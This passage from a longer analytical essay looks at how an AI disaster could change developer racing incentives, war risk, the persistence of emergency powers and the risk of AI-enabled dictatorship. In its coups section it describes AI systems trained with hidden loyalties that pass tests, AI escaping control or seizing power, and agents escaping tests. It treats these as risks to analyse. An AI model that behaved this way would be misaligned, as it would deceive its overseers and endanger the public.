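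A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and an AI disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The value of µ determines how much capability matters. When µ is small, teams have similar capabilities and can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also takes an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team cuts its safety, and so does its rival. They stop only when the gain and the loss are equal, at a safety level of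 0.5.

In general, the teams settle at

s = µ / (en)

when µ is less than *en*, and at complete safety otherwise. In the example, the risk of disaster is 50%. Both teams would be better off with complete safety, because each would still win half the time and no AI would cause a disaster. But each has a reason to cut corners if the other does not.

Knowing more about other teams' capabilities can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability in this example. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk is 67%. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/*e*. The lead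 averages one third in this example, so the risk is still 67%.

The model's formulas give these risks when one condition changes at a time:

| Conditions | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters half as much (µ = 0.5) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
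| A third team joins | 67% | 75% | 75% |

These are useful for seeing which changes make a race safer, but they are not forecasts of AI risk, since nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*.

### What a disaster would change in the race

The most important change would probably be to enmity, *e*. If Americans wrongly believed that China had killed thousands of their fellow citizens, *e* would rise. Raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 42% to 67% when everyone's capabilities are known, and from zero to 50% when no one's are known. If both countries suffered the attack and agreed that an AI had done it, *e* might fall instead.

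Enmity in this model can also fall without anyone liking their rivals more, because *e* measures how bad a rival's success is compared with an AI disaster. Suppose a government rates its own success at 100 and both a rival's success and an AI disaster at 0, so that *e* is 1. A terrible accident then convinces it that an AI disaster would be far worse, at −100. Relative to its own success, the rival's success is now half as bad as a disaster, so *e* is 0.5. A warning shot could therefore make a race safer even between enemies.

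Hendrycks and colleagues fear the opposite attitude. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the model, these officials would have an *e* of about 1 or higher.

How an attack changes the leader's advantage depends on which team it damages. With *e* = 1 and capabilities known to all, a team with a lead of 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind, which leaves a 40% risk. If an attack on its data centers cut the lead to 0.2, the risk would double to 80%. Damage to the runner-up would let the leader be more careful.

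A disaster might also change the number of teams. A frightened government could merge its country's AI companies into one national project, while other governments started their own. More teams usually make the race riskier. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot. In that case, having more teams makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that had to skimp on safety to compete.

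Governments would surely spy on each other more after a disaster, and the model suggests that knowing each other's capabilities makes racing more dangerous. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend could still help, even though they would also reveal capabilities, because the model assumes that the teams cannot make a binding agreement. Inspections might let them agree on high safety levels and check that both sides comply, which could matter far more than the extra temptation to race. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

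The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that there is one race, that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and that a winner whose AI works gets the full prize. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to question the last assumption. If damaging AI incidents become common, the value of AI to a country will depend on its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. On this view, careful countries may be better competitors, and a disaster could make governments realize this. But the argument is strongest when accidents mostly harm the country that was careless. If a disaster would harm every country equally, each still has a reason to cut corners on safety.

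It is therefore hard to say in general whether a disaster would make the race more dangerous. That depends heavily on who or what people blame, because the same attack could increase hostility if they blamed a rival and reduce it if they blamed AI.

### How much war adds to existential risk

Clare estimates about a one-in-three chance of a war between great powers before 2050. Most wars stay fairly small, but a few become enormous. In a database of 95 wars between states since 1816, the median number of battle deaths is 8,000 and the average is 334,000. A limited retaliation therefore may not stay limited.

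Clare puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The range is wide because he combines very different methods. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to past wars. It implies that any given war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of killing everyone, or about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. Clare thinks this is too high because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than the Second World War. His earlier estimate, which *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) describes as simple and rough, was just under 1%.

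His other method is to add up the dangers from particular weapons. He assigns about 0.005% each to nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. This gives him a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. He then roughly doubles that range to include wars that leave survivors but permanently damage humanity's prospects.

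Clare also gives a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. If nearly all the direct existential risk comes from such wars, each would carry a risk of between 0.1% and 4.4%. An AI disaster that raised the chance of war by ten percentage points would then add about 0.01 to 0.4 percentage points of existential risk.

This is small compared with what a more dangerous AI race might add. In the earlier illustration, where p₁ is 10%, a rise in p₂ to 15% adds 5 percentage points. Clare's estimate deliberately leaves out such indirect effects, including the possibility that great-power conflict leads someone to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI by mistake. If these numbers are even roughly right, the worst long-run effect of a mistaken retaliation would probably be hostility during the development of advanced AI, though the war itself could kill millions.

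A note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *great power conflict*, argues that the overall long-term consequences of a great power war are hard to evaluate because it is unclear what technological progress and AI safety would look like afterward. For instance, a war might destroy enough chip factories to delay AI for years, but nobody can confidently say whether the countries that resumed work would be more careful.

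### Agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case of a shared fright that led to arms control. Important messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and in June 1963, eight months after it ended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications line. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

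The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, and governments could make similar agreements about AI. A well-tested hotline might keep a government from retaliating against the wrong country, and a treaty could ban the most dangerous kinds of training. The two countries remained enemies after 1963, so governments evidently don't need to trust each other much to make such agreements.

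However, the crisis did not end the arms race. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, when it exceeded 64,000, and the Soviet Union kept developing bioweapons after signing a convention against them in 1972. Negotiations for a test ban had begun in 1958, so the crisis helped complete an agreement that diplomats had already spent years on. A government that wants to benefit from a future AI warning shot should probably have a draft treaty ready.

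Verification would also be harder. Countries could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from far away, and the treaty allowed underground tests partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. It is much harder to tell from a distance what a data center is training. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a moratorium on AI without verification would be ineffective, since each side would fear the other was continuing in secret. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect data centers without revealing their owners' secrets, but they admit this is speculative.

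The crisis also differed from an AI attack because Kennedy and Khrushchev knew whose missiles were in Cuba and compromised before there were mass casualties. After a deadly attack of unknown origin, leaders would face public anger and might not agree on what had happened. The precedent is most encouraging for an AI disaster that harms both countries and that investigators trace to a rogue AI before either side retaliates.

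## September 11 and Covid-19: do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

After a deadly AI attack, a government would probably claim powers it does not normally have. It might search computers without a warrant, take over data centers or ban public meetings. Some of these powers could save lives, but if officials kept them after the danger had passed, the country would develop its next advanced AI with fewer checks on the people in charge, which could raise p₂.

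*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of the world's constitutions have explicit rules for a state of emergency, in which a government gains extra powers or may suspend some rights. Some emergency measures last much longer than others. Covid-19 lockdowns have ended almost everywhere, but many of the powers that the United States adopted after September 11, 2001 lasted for decades.

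### The ratchet hypothesis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government, the economist Robert Higgs made the classic argument that emergency powers persist. He described a ratchet effect, in which government grows quickly in a crisis and then shrinks, but not all the way back. Econlib's *Government Growth* applies this idea to the two world wars and the Great Depression. Much of the wartime expansion ended with the wars, but some of it survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

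Higgs thinks government grows so much in a crisis partly because it can hide the cost. The public demands action, but people may object if they see the full cost in their taxes. A government can avoid that objection by giving orders instead of raising taxes. If it drafts soldiers, it doesn't have to pay wages high enough to attract volunteers, and much of the cost falls on the draftees without appearing in the budget.

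Higgs attributes government's failure to shrink back mainly to a change in ideology. After living under wider powers for years, many people come to see them as normal. An essay from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, stresses that in his framework a crisis alone is not enough to make government grow permanently. If most people are hostile to the new powers, they may force the government to give them up.

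This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because almost any outcome could fit some story about ideology. What Higgs cares about is also hard to measure. The review *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past* explains that he is concerned with government's coercive power, which he believes the size of government rarely reflects.

In a debate on Econlib (2014), the economist Bryan Caplan said he had been impressed by Tyler Cowen's example of Sweden, which developed big government despite avoiding both world wars. Higgs complained that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed. Sweden's example shows that governments can grow without fighting a war, but wars could still have a lasting effect on the countries that fight them.

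### What happened to the powers adopted after September 11

The attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within a week, the United States authorized military force against those responsible, and in October Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance. Other powers followed, some in secret.

| Power | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Military force against those behind the attacks (2001) | None | Still in force more than 20 years later |
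| 16 surveillance provisions of the PATRIOT Act (2001) | End of 2005 | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| Bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Depended on one of the two temporary provisions | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| Surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants (Section 702, 2008) | Every few years | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 |
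| Secret CIA prisons and brutal interrogation | None | President Obama banned them in 2009 |
| Detention without trial at Guantánamo Bay (2002) | None | Still in use more than 20 years later |

Presidents also extended the authorization of military force to groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, which formed years after the attacks.

Congress had to reconsider the PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions because they had expiry dates, but it then made most of them permanent. Three days after the attacks, President Bush declared a national emergency, which would lapse unless the president renewed it every year. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden all renewed it, which suggests that an expiry date does little to limit emergency powers when renewal is routine.

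The phone records program ended because Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed it in 2013 and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the PATRIOT Act did not authorize it. A government oversight board had also found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Without the leak, most Americans would not have known there was a program to object to.

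The last two temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. When Congress tried to revive them, President Trump threatened a veto because he believed the FBI had spied on his election campaign. The lapse did reduce the government's powers, but it did not reflect a judgement that the terrorist threat had passed.

Most of the powers that survived mainly affect foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. That may be part of the reason the powers survived, but it is not a complete explanation, because Section 702 also lets the government collect Americans' messages to foreigners under surveillance.

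*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers whether terrorism weakens democracy through emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression or a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does most damage by making the state grow faster and by corroding politics. The American case partly fits this conclusion, since permanent laws and agencies became more important than the formal emergency. But the United States kept holding competitive elections, and the opposition won the presidency in 2008. September 11 is therefore good evidence that emergency powers can last, but weak evidence that they lead to authoritarian rule.

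### Covid-19 in 144 countries

The pandemic is a better test of how governments in general behave, because nearly all of them faced the same threat at once. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) covers 144 countries from March to December 2020, using data from V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy.

They did not count ordinary lockdowns, school closures or postponed elections as violations of democratic standards, since a democratic government may need them in a pandemic. Instead, they looked for seven kinds of abuse:

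- discrimination against minorities
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, such as freedom from torture
- violent enforcement
- emergency measures without a time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

They rated the severity of each, added up the ratings and divided by the maximum possible score. This gave each country an index from 0 (no violations) to 1.

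Only 14 countries had no violations during 2020. Media restrictions were the most common kind, with major violations in 90 countries. Fifty-one countries, including democracies such as Mexico, adopted measures without a time limit, and 43 had such measures in place in December. That is not yet evidence of a ratchet, because the pandemic was still killing many people that month. Autocracies did worse than democracies on average, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

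The violations did not seem to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's index and its reported Covid-19 deaths after adjusting for differences in health care, age and earlier levels of democracy. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, but probably because their governments could hide them. The study doesn't prove that the violations had no effect on deaths, and it didn't test whether lockdowns worked. But it weakens leaders' claim that they must violate democratic standards to protect the public.

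Violations became less common over time. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) extended the data to June 2021. The number of countries with no violations doubled from 17 to 34 in a year, while the number with major violations fell from 37 to 19. The average index fell from 0.24 to 0.18. Early in the pandemic, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) had judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline. A year later, Kolvani and colleagues concluded that the worst fears had not come true, though 110 of the 144 countries still had at least one violation.

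Formal states of emergency declined even faster. According to International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), 93 countries had one in March 2020, but the average after 1 July was 51. Later waves of infection were much larger than the first, so many governments ended their states of emergency while the danger was growing, the opposite of what we would expect if emergency powers worked like a simple ratchet.

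Democracies also mostly continued to hold elections during the pandemic. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

How long a state's Covid-19 emergency lasted depended on politics as well as disease. In February 2022, 25 American states still had emergency orders, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). They included 12 of the 14 states where Democrats controlled the governorship and the legislature, but only 8 of the 23 where Republicans controlled both. Some governors, including Maryland's, ended an emergency and later declared another. A government can therefore let its emergency powers lapse and still respond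 if the danger returns.

### Where the damage lasted

El Salvador is one of the clearest cases of lasting damage. Its courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele for encouraging arbitrary arrests under Covid-19 rules. He defied them and, as Kolvani and colleagues report, orchestrated a purge of the judges in May 2021. The next year, when the courts could no longer restrain him, his allies in the legislature approved a 30-day state of emergency against criminal gangs. The time limit didn't restrain him either, because they renewed the emergency every month for years.

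Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, invoked emergency powers in July 2021, during protests and a severe wave of Covid-19. He suspended parliament and a year later introduced a constitution that gave him much more power. The pandemic was one of his justifications, along with political deadlock and a weak economy, so it is hard to say how much it contributed.

Elsewhere, governments ended the state of emergency but kept new laws. International IDEA names Azerbaijan, Belarus, Bulgaria, Hungary, Russia, Serbia and Turkey among the countries that passed laws limiting speech or the media, supposedly to fight misinformation about the virus. A government could use such laws against its critics long after the pandemic. This is close to what Higgs describes, and a count of active emergencies would miss it.

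Broad measures of democracy did not recover much either. The world's average score on the *Economist*'s index was 5.28 out of 10 in 2021 and 5.29 in 2022, even though many countries lifted their restrictions in 2022, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Economist 2022 democracy report*. This could mean some of the losses from the pandemic lasted. But the score had been falling since at least 2015, when it was 5.55, and other causes of decline may have offset any recovery.

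### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Evidence from before the pandemic is more worrying. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a democracy had, say, a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 7%.

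However, a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare an emergency, and might have weakened democracy without one. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%. It compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and may also make the patient worse.

Turkey is one of the examples in Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it for two years. During that time voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency, and when the emergency ended, parliament wrote some of the emergency powers into ordinary law. But Erdoğan had put heavy pressure on journalists and courts before the coup attempt. The emergency gave him an opportunity, but nobody can know how far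 he would have gone without it.

Hungary raises the same problem. Edgell and colleagues criticize a 2020 law that gave the government broad power to rule by decree, but the Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid move towards autocracy to 2010. International IDEA found that weak and mid-range democracies were more likely to declare a Covid-19 emergency than strong democracies or dictatorships. Dictators often don't need an emergency to restrict people's rights, and strong democracies may manage with ordinary laws. The countries that declare emergencies are therefore already more fragile than many of those that don't. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or past level of democracy, but they can hardly adjust for its leader's hidden intentions.

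*Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) avoids much of this problem by studying storms, which no leader can choose. It compares democracy in 47 island countries between 1950 and 2020, 35 of which had at least one storm. It measures democracy with the Polity2 score, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and adjusts for permanent differences between countries, worldwide changes in each year and each country's own long-term trend.

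A storm lowered a country's score by about 0.69 points the next year, or 3.45% of the 20-point scale. Using a measure that accounts for the storms' strength and frequency, the drop was 4.25%. Scores stayed lower for a few years. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2009, found a fall of 10.1% over the following five years, according to Deakin University.

Rahman and colleagues explain the result as a kind of bargain. After a storm, people who have lost their homes may revolt unless the government helps them. The government provides relief but also restricts political rights, which citizens tolerate because they need the help. Foreign aid may pay for part of the relief. In support, they found that storms were followed by weaker political rights but not by more coups, and that the share of people made homeless mattered but not the share killed.

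The Dominican Republic is their main historical example. A hurricane killed about 2,000 people there in 1930, three and a half weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and let him take any steps he thought necessary. He organized relief quickly but kept martial law until 1934, by which time he had silenced the opposition. Trujillo was not committed to democracy before the hurricane, so even in this case the disaster helped a leader who was ready to exploit it.

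The study is the best evidence that a disaster can itself weaken democracy, but the average effect is less than one point out of 20. Rahman and colleagues also found no clear effect in coastal or landlocked countries. They argue that a storm can hit most of a small island at once but only part of a larger country. If that explains the difference, an AI disaster that cut off power and water across a whole country might have effects more like those of an island storm. But the difference could also arise because small islands have weaker institutions or depend more on aid.

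Shocks do not always help autocrats. Rahman and colleagues cite Brueckner and Ciccone's finding that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa rose after droughts reduced people's incomes. A government that responds badly to a disaster may lose power to people who want more democracy.

### What makes governments give powers back

Nobody has calculated how often emergency powers outlast their emergencies, and the answer would depend on what counts as a separate power. The evidence suggests that most governments end the most visible restrictions within a few years, but new laws and surveillance powers often stay. Emergencies seem most likely to seriously damage democracy where courts and legislatures are already weak.

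Time limits can help end emergency powers. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) covers 48 countries and territories and finds that most emergency declarations, and a large majority of laws written for the pandemic, expired automatically. Portugal's emergencies lasted 15 days unless the government renewed them. Democracy Digest describes two checks on the ratchet: time limits like these and independent watchdogs that publicize abuses. The phone records case supports the value of publicity, although the decisive publicity came from a leak.

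Formal rules do much less if nobody independent can enforce them. A discussion on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, found no strong evidence that constitutional safeguards limit abuse. Egypt's 2014 constitution was meant to end an almost permanent state of emergency that began in 1967, but the country was soon under emergency rule again. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that governments that formally notified others they were suspending some rights tended to commit fewer abuses, though this did not always hold where democracy was already declining.

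Courts made a clear difference in some poorer countries. In Lesotho, the prime minister closed parliament in March 2020, and the High Court ruled this illegal a month later. Parliament met again, and the country's index of violations fell from 0.4 to 0.1 by June 2021. El Salvador's judges also ruled against their president, but Lesotho differed in that its government obeyed the ruling.

How long emergency powers last probably also depends on the kind of danger. People could see when Covid-19 had become less deadly, and the restrictions disrupted almost everyone's life, so governments were under constant pressure to lift them. Terrorism has no comparable end point, and most Americans rarely notice the powers the government uses against it.

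An AI disaster would probably be more like terrorism than Covid-19 in this respect. Even after people had stopped the AI responsible, someone could build another, so officials could plausibly claim for decades that the danger remained. Few voters would feel the effects of state control over data centers, and AI could make surveillance of ordinary people much cheaper and harder to notice. Legislators could make these powers easier to end by deciding in advance what evidence would justify keeping them and by requiring a vote for each renewal. These rules would be most useful in countries where the government can still lose such a vote.

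## Emergency control of AI and permanent authoritarian rule

After September 11 and Covid-19, governments still depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey. A government with very capable AI might not need those people. If it took control of AI after a disaster and nobody could remove that government from power, humanity would have survived the disaster but suffered another kind of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that Ord calls this outcome an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia".

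The danger is hard to avoid because there are also good reasons to give governments more control over a technology that has just killed many people.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The paper's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom considers this luck.

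Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A very large AI disaster could be this bad and still be recoverable.

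Bostrom argues for surveillance and global government largely by elimination. Stopping all technological progress would mean permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. Keeping a dangerous discovery secret works only until someone else makes it. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction doesn't help much if one person is enough to cause it, and he guesses that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining option is to catch these people before they act. If a single attack could kill billions, every country would have to do this, and some authority would have to compel the countries that refused.

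He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to build this system, to weigh against others, but he does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build the system. Surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if the wrong people captured it, no other country would be left to show that there was a better way to live. Even an unused system would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could turn it on. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and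 also warns against relying too much on governance.

### What a government might do after an AI disaster

Bostrom thinks a few spectacular disasters would make extreme measures popular. If terrorists had destroyed several great cities, he thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out such an attack if it were easy. At one in a million, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and the policy would imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

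An AI disaster would justify such measures only if it had a similar cause. If terrorists used a widely available model to design a pathogen, the comparison with easy nuclear bombs would be fairly close. But if laboratories had cut corners in a race, the government would need to control a few developers, and monitoring ordinary people would do little good. Bostrom himself treats a race to build superintelligence as a problem of incentives among powerful actors, and doubts that domestic surveillance helps much with such problems.

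The amount of computing power a dangerous system needs also matters. If training one takes many thousands of specialized chips, inspectors can watch the data centers, much as they watch uranium enrichment plants. If people can build or run one on a home computer, the case for monitoring everybody becomes much stronger. The four measures below therefore address different dangers and would concentrate power to very different degrees.

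| Measure | What it might prevent | Effect on the concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses to develop or use dangerous models | Careless development and some misuse | Small if courts can overturn unfair refusals |
| Control of data centers and chip sales | Secret training of powerful systems | Moderate, because officials decide who may build advanced AI |
| A single national AI project | Racing between domestic companies | Large, because a few people control the most capable systems |
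| Mass monitoring | Attacks by individuals with ordinary computers | Large, because the same system can find political opponents |

A government can start with the narrower measures. Bostrom suggests reducing the risk from engineered pathogens by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. This would inconvenience some biologists but would not require recording what people say at home.

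Nationalizing AI development is harder to judge. It could end a reckless race between companies and prevent company leaders from using AI to seize power. But it would also put the most capable systems under one chain of command, probably in secret, when frightened people would be unlikely to object.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the research organization Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group take over a country.

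One route to permanent authoritarian rule is to make AI systems loyal to particular people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally normally needs officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them. If AI systems did much of this work and their developers had built them to obey the president rather than the law, far fewer people could refuse. An emergency provides an excuse to build systems this way, because a commander can act faster without having to wait for a court.

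AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A developer, or someone with secret access to the training process, might train a system to behave normally in tests but serve that person when the opportunity came. If the army and the police both adopted the system, a coup could begin inside institutions that appeared independent of each other. The system might also pass the loyalty on to later models if it helped train them.

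The third way is exclusive access to advanced capabilities. A few leaders might have AI much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. This could easily happen after a disaster, since a government might ban powerful AI for everybody except its own project. The ban would make terrorism less likely, but journalists, legislators and judges would have only weaker systems to check on the project.

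These coups would also make it easier for AI to take power for itself. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. If the AI handed power to the plotters as instructed, that would be some evidence that developers had learned to control it. But a group in a hurry might find out too late that developers had not learned to control the AI it was using.

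The probability *p₂* therefore includes two dangers, and emergency control could reduce one while increasing the other. Suppose, for illustration, that without a disaster the 10% risk in developing advanced AI consists of 8 percentage points from AI escaping human control and 2 from permanent human tyranny. Strict controls after a disaster might cut the 8 points to 4. If they also raised the risk of tyranny from 2 points to 5, the total would still fall to 9%. If they raised it to 7, the total would be 11%, and the disaster would have made the future more dangerous even though the controls had made AI less likely to escape. A government's record on AI accidents would therefore not be enough to judge its response.

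### Would AI make a dictatorship permanent?

The worst regimes of the 20th century did not last long. In a chapter quoted by Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's supposed thousand-year empire lasted less than 13 years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese life return to something more normal after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is naturally short-lived or these endings were luck. If they were luck, a future regime might last much longer.

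*Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical reasons totalitarian regimes collapse. Resistance includes defection by the regime's own servants and revolt by the population. AI would affect each of these differently.

**Succession.** Every dictator dies, and the next leader may not want to continue the same policies. Medical advances might let a dictator live much longer, and he could order AI systems, which do not age, to keep enforcing certain rules after his death. He could also store many copies of his instructions and have the systems check that nobody had altered them. But instructions that seemed clear to him could become ambiguous a century later, and anyone with the authority to reinterpret them would have some of the freedom that Deng had. For AI to solve the succession problem completely, the dictator would need to trust it more than any human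 heir.

**Defection.** In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom mentions that they held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases at one point. The coup still failed within days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and police could remove this obstacle if they reliably obeyed. This is probably the most important change, since even very brutal rulers have always needed many armed people to cooperate. The engineers who keep the machines running would still have some power to refuse until robots could do their jobs too.

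**Revolt.** AI could read everyone's messages and identify organizers before a protest began, while human informers can do this for only a small part of the population. Strikes would also put little pressure on rulers if machines did most of the work. Bostrom raises the possibility that rulers would kill much of their own population once they no longer needed workers or feared rebellion. He adds that they might also have less reason to do so, because an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost to the rulers. People living comfortably might be safer from being killed, but they would also be less likely to rebel.

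A dictatorship that used AI to strengthen its control at home would still face foreign pressure, because its rivals could have AI as well. They could defeat it in a war, shelter its opponents or show its citizens a better way to live. The regime could escape this pressure if it gained a decisive lead in AI or controlled a world government created to prevent another disaster. Several dictatorships might also agree to leave one another alone, so a world with many countries is not completely safe.

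Foreign competition has a very large effect in Caplan's estimates. He asked how likely a world totalitarian government is to emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib, 2008). In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he answers 5%. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. He admits that the question involves guesswork, and he wrote before modern AI, but his two conditional estimates differ by a factor of 250.

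A permanent dictatorship therefore seems possible but far from inevitable. It would require AI much more reliable than the agents that escaped their tests in 2026, and probably dominance over other countries. A disaster that destroyed most data centers would make such a dictatorship harder to establish for a while. The most worrying disaster would leave AI development almost intact and give one government a reason and the public support to take it over.

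### One dominant power or several?

A world with many independent powers has its own dangers, so preventing a dictatorship is not the only consideration. William MacAskill argues that if several states have superintelligent AI, a war or an arms race could cause civilization to collapse in more ways, and humanity would then have to develop advanced AI again. If one broadly trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and much of the world's military power, fewer actors could start such a war. The coalition could also coordinate defenses against pandemics and retire the most dangerous technologies.

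MacAskill calls a malevolent or incompetent dominant power terrifying and presents his argument as shifting the balance only slightly. A rough calculation suggests that he is right to be modest. If there were a 10% chance of such a collapse and then a 10% risk in the second attempt, together they would add about one percentage point of existential risk. If concentrating power halved the chance of collapse, it would reduce that risk by about half a point. An equal increase in the risk of permanent tyranny would cancel the benefit.

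Commenters on his argument also doubt that concentrated power would be so stable. One warns that trying to achieve it could cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. Rival leaders who feared a strategic monopoly might strike first to keep their own power, even if they believed the winning country's AI would be good for their citizens. This objection is weaker if the main powers build the coalition together, but a government seeking control right after a disaster might be unwilling to wait for the others.

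Another commenter suggests that a world government might face more unrest, because rulers who don't need people's support against foreign enemies might exploit people more. This is a good objection to a world government that relies on human police. If AI police could suppress any revolt, the exploitation might continue without the unrest, which would avoid a collapse but leave people much worse off.

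The same commenter thinks AI systems might be more likely to turn against humanity under a single power. If several groups of AI systems were competing, each might value humans as allies against the others. This is speculative, and AI systems might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with us.

On balance, the argument supports cooperation on a few extreme dangers more than it supports a single ruler. Bostrom limits his own proposal in a similar way. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, the world needs to be able to prevent acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization, but this is no reason for a world authority to decide how people should live in other respects. However, Bostrom concedes that a dominant superpower acting without consent could also provide the necessary protection, so the hypothesis alone is not a reason to prefer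 a legitimate authority.

### Controls that people can still undo

A government can gain new powers after an AI disaster without moving towards tyranny. A licensing agency that can close an unsafe laboratory has real power over its owners, but this is ordinary regulation if the owners can appeal to an independent court and voters can replace the government that appointed the agency's leaders. Entrenchment begins when the people in charge use their powers to stop anyone from replacing them or taking those powers away.

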